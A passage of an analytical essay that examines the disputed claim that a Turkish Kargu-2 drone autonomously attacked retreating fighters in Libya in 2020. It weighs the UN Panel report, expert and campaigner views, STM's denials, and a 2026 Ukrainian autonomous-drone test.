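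*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, dates the attack to 2021. That cannot be right, because the retreat from Tripoli was over by June 2020 and the UN mission announced a ceasefire that October. The survey cites the Panel's report, which was published in 2021, so the publication year was probably mistaken for the year of the attack. The survey also calls Libya "one of the first documented cases" of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. "One of the first" is more modest than most of the 2021 headlines, but "documented" is a much stronger claim, since the Panel published no evidence of how any drone chose a target.

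Some recent articles do not mention Libya. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers the Ukrainian test that New Scientist reported in June 2026, and describes it as the "first publicly reported use", if confirmed, of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. Newspapers around the world had publicly reported such a use in Libya five years earlier, whether or not those reports were accurate. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) uses "first" more carefully, limiting it to deaths that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop.

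## Disputes over the story: experts, campaigners and Turkish officials

The experts reporters consulted in June 2021 mostly agreed that the UN report did not make clear what the drone had done, but they disagreed about whether the story was important.

### Was it new?

Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on Twitter that she could not see why the story had "gotten so much traction", according to NPR's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021). She told The New York Times that armies had been using loitering munitions for years and that several manufacturers already claimed theirs could act autonomously. The Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it, or what difference it made to the fighting. Franke wanted more discussion of autonomy in weapons but didn't think Libya was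 a "groundbreaking, novel moment" in that discussion.

She was clearly right about loitering munitions in general. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study based on a catalogue of 24 such weapons, cites Azerbaijan's use of the Israeli Harop in 2016. The Kargu-2 may not have been the only loitering munition new to Libya, either. In April 2020 a photograph on social media showed the fuselage of a Polish Warmate there. The manufacturer confirmed the identification, but it is unclear who had brought the weapon to Libya.

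Kallenborn answered that the Kargu-2 differs from the radar-seeking Harpy, another loitering munition, because it appears to use machine learning to identify its targets, including people. He said it could therefore mistake a civilian for a soldier, which a Harpy would not do.

Bode and Watts's catalogue gives him some support. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two loitering munitions, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. They also found that manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as needing an operator to authorise each strike, so Franke's remark that they are "quite autonomous" looks too broad. However, much of this evidence comes from manufacturers' claims about their products. It shows that STM marketed the Kargu-2 as different from most loitering munitions, but Franke could still be right that it did nothing new in Libya.

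### The Harpy and the land mine

In an analysis for The Verge on 3 June, which Rešlová reprints, James Vincent attributed much of the argument to the lack of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Some experts objected that the news stories, following the Panel, did not clearly distinguish these from loitering munitions. Vincent provisionally defined them as "machines that target combatants without human oversight". That definition covers the Harpy, which its manufacturer calls an autonomous weapon, but it also covers land mines. On this basis, killer robots had existed for decades, and the first attack by one could not have been in Libya.

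Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" had shifted over the decades. He said people disagree about whether to call loitering munitions autonomous weapons. The Harpy is an uncertain precedent, because Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

UNIDIR's commentary sets a much higher standard for "lethal autonomy" and calls the drones "not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". It argues that if the Kargus merely locked onto targets and tracked them by camera, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. It associates lethal autonomy with features such as ranking objectives, adapting complex tactics and making decisions according to the legal principles of conflict. The commentary suggests that the drones could perhaps tell people from cars but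 could probably do none of those things. It adds that somebody had still "programmed" them, which is a form of human control.

The Red Cross description is much easier to meet. Once active, the weapon only has to select and strike something that matches a stored profile. A drone that recognised a human shape and dived at it would qualify, even if its software was crude. So a strike in Libya could have met the Red Cross's standard for an autonomous attack but not UNIDIR's.

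Elke Schwarz, who is affiliated with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted to get away from these "slippery and political" debates and told The Verge that people should ask what a system does and how. That seems sensible, but outside observers could not say what the system had done in this case.

### Was it used autonomously?

McDonald thought the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but added that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out on Twitter that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers. Even with a count of the dead, it would have been hard to tell which weapon had killed them.

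Kallenborn read more into the Panel's text, but what he said it "heavily implies" varied between articles. In the Bulletin, he said it implied that people had died. According to The Verge, he said it implied that the attack had used machine learning. The New York Times quoted him using the phrase just after he had questioned whether the drone chose its own target and whether it harmed anyone while doing so. The Panel's sentence about programming suggests autonomous use, but paragraphs 63 and 64 don't mention machine learning, and the only "casualties" in them are air-defence systems.

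Later in June, Kallenborn sounded closer to the sceptics. In the article from George Mason University, he said "the only real question" was now "Did one KARGU-2 operator decide to use the autonomous operation against humans?" He conceded that Libya was not a "particularly spectacular or even clear example", but argued that the media attention mattered in itself because it might get governments to discuss the risks.

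According to UNIDIR's commentary, people at the scene probably could not have answered Kallenborn's question, because autonomous and piloted flight look alike from the ground. Kallenborn gives the same reason for his own doubts. The specifications do not settle the matter either. The commentary says a contractor's boasts about AI are about as credible as a bad actor's assurance that a human is always in charge, and that even taking the weapon apart will not always show what it can do.

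The same commentary predicts that such drones will fail "constantly" in a complex environment, and treats their use in Libya as proof that the technology will be used in combat whether or not it is ready. That conclusion is too strong given the doubts above, because if operators steered every Kargu by hand, the drones' use in Libya shows little about anyone's willingness to trust unreliable target recognition.

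### Lawful use as the better question

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, called the press debate over a first robot killing "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. His essay, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, is dated 10 June 2021 and appeared on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War blog. He would ask instead whether the drone could operate within the law of armed conflict, and whether its users employed it lawfully. The Panel recorded violations of that law elsewhere in its report but did not say whether the use of the Kargu-2 was one.

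Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. Image recognition may be able to do this when the enemy wears uniform, but many fighters in a civil war don't. Nasu proposes restricting the drone to areas where commanders expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to make sure none are there. He thinks this would remove almost all of the difficulty.

The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless. Nasu notes that this may have mattered in Libya because the troops there were retreating. A drone's camera might detect a man throwing away his rifle, but it might well miss one who is unconscious or bleeding internally, and it could misjudge one who is unable to drop his weapon. A commander who launched the drone knowing this might in effect be ordering his side to give no quarter, which is illegal whatever weapon is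 used.

Nasu therefore sees no need for human judgment at the moment of the strike, provided people have set suitable limits beforehand. Commanders remain accountable in any case. He also asks why a drone that picks out combatants, if it can, should be less humane than long-range artillery that hits everyone in an area.

One reply, from a Red Cross statement of August 2021, is that such a weapon risks replacing a human decision about life and death with sensors and software. The Red Cross would permit some autonomous weapons against military objects, with limits on area and duration similar to Nasu's, but would ban those that target people. The ban would cover a Kargu-2 hunting soldiers by itself, even if it made no mistakes.

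Nasu is right that a robot's attack can be lawful and a pilot's unlawful, but whether the drone acted autonomously is still evidence about whether the attack was lawful. An operator watching the camera feed might have seen that a man was wounded and called off the attack. If nobody was watching, the drone's software would have had to recognise that he was wounded.

### The campaigners

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, treated the use of such weapons in Libya as settled fact. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* opens by stating that a UN report "has revealed" their use there. It then quotes the Panel's sentence about fighters being hunted, but in its version they were "remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems", with the Kargu-2 as an example.

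When the campaign quoted the Panel's sentence, it put an ellipsis where nothing was missing and left out the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal" after "by" without marking the cut. This removed the possibility that piloted drones did the hunting. CNET had shortened the sentence in nearly the same way, but the campaign had worked on this subject for years and had more reason to notice what the "or" meant.

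The campaign also said that this was the first UN report to note the use of autonomous weapons. This claim is narrower than the newspapers' claim about a first attack, and the Panel's choice of label makes it plausible. The campaign called for urgent negotiations on "prohibitions and regulations" that would preserve meaningful human control and keep machines from targeting people.

Mary Wareham, the arms advocacy director at Human Rights Watch and a founding coordinator of the campaign, made a better argument in an email to The New York Times. She wrote that loitering munitions show how human control over life-and-death decisions "is eroding, potentially to an unacceptable point", and called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Her argument concerns a whole class of weapons and a trend, so it would hold even if people had flown every Kargu in Libya manually. It is also consistent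 with Franke's view that these weapons had been around for some time.

James Dawes, a professor at Macalester College who has written about autonomous weapons, was more pessimistic, telling the newspaper that the world was losing the "race to regulate these weapons". Kallenborn was very worried about misidentified targets, but Dawes called that danger "the least of our worries" compared with an arms race. Kallenborn credited the campaign with not "talking science fiction" but opposed a broad ban because the weapons are so hard to define.

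### The Turkish denials

Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) has the most specific account from the Turkish side. Military sources, speaking anonymously in June, confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times. They said that the drones flew to the target area autonomously and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. Readers can check neither this account nor the Panel's. The sources had nothing to lose by denying autonomous strikes, but admitting that the drone was used was a concession, since the Panel held Turkey responsible for sending it in breach of the embargo.

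STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the story in an interview that Nikkei Asia published on 20 June 2021. EurAsian Times reported him as saying that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before it happens. "Autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet," Güleryüz said. He added that STM believed, on ethical grounds, that a human should be involved.

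On 16 July the defence publisher Shephard Media carried the company's denial again, in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Bode and Watts quote Güleryüz as saying there that the drone's AI is "mostly" for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that "therefore" the drone cannot launch fully autonomous attacks. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a drone that can fly itself to an area and pick out a person there already has most of what an autonomous attack requires. The only remaining difference could be whether the software requires an operator's command before it attacks.

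In a press release about exports on 21 July, STM repeated that operators had "complete control" of each mission. In January 2023 the Associated Press quoted a spokesperson who dismissed the UN's information as "speculative, unverified".

İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but not that it could. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, an undated article on a Turkish defence site, he said that the Turkish Armed Forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, but also that "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." This is hard to reconcile with Güleryüz's "we are not there yet". Kallenborn cited both Demir's denial and his admission in 2025.

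Demir's assurance is also limited because it concerns the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces, while the Panel was describing an offensive by GNA forces. Unless Turkish soldiers were operating the drones, it is weak evidence of how anyone used them in Libya. TurDef further reported him as saying that people control the flight to the target, which STM and Al-Monitor's sources described as autonomous. TurDef's English is rough, however, and may misstate what he said.

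Bode and Watts think STM's denials "explicitly" contradict its earlier marketing. The contradiction seems less clear-cut to me, because in a promotional video from April 2018 STM promised a drone that could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates".

Somebody would have had to enter those coordinates, so the promised capability falls short of the Panel's "fire, forget and find". But the video also advertised "real time target detection" and showed the drone apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck before hitting it.

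After the UN report, STM stopped calling the Kargu-2 an "autonomous" attack drone and began to stress that the operator performs the strike. Bode and Watts conclude that STM had probably changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself. They suspect that the company wanted to limit the damage to its reputation, which is plausible given the timing. NPR mentioned a survey, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 62% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons.

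By 2026 the company was boasting about autonomy again. STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus had attacked targets with live ammunition at a Turkish military exercise on 20 May, and Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" in the announcement, published the next day. A single operator launched the swarm, and the drones detected and classified the targets themselves. According to STM, drones in the swarm can also distinguish people from vehicles and attack whichever suits their warhead. This is hard to reconcile with the ethical principle Güleryüz stated five years earlier, or with the product page, which still describes the operator as performing the strike. The exercise doesn't show what the drones in Libya could do, since STM had six years to improve the software.

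### Ukraine's ten drones

The Ukrainian test that New Scientist reported in June 2026 is a stronger candidate for the first killing by a fully autonomous drone. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video, and that the drones would kill everything they saw. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the Ukrainians concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

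This is much better evidence about autonomy than anything from Libya. A named supplier says the drones were meant to find and kill people without an operator, and that nobody could have intervened. For Libya, there is the Panel's sentence about programming, which has no public source, and the manufacturer denies the whole account.

The evidence of deaths is also better in the Ukrainian case, because bodies were found there, whereas the Panel's passage on the Kargu-2 doesn't mention any. But there was no video, so nobody saw the drones kill those soldiers. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and a shell or a piloted drone could have killed them before the inspection.

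Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to play up autonomy, whereas STM had one to play it down in 2021. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and is building a 64-drone interceptor battery that needs a human only for the last step. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal noted in August, and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

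The experts who commented were again divided. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic called the news horrendous and a theft of human dignity. Another inferred, presumably because the test was a one-off, that it had shown drones fight better with humans in the loop.

New Scientist's headline presents the test as a first, but Tom's Hardware called the interview the "most compelling evidence yet", which leaves open the possibility that Libya came first. A reader commenting below that article mentioned the Kargu-2 and suggested that what was new might be that the people who launched the drones had "actually admitted" it. So far, though, a supplier has admitted it, and the Ukrainian military has not.
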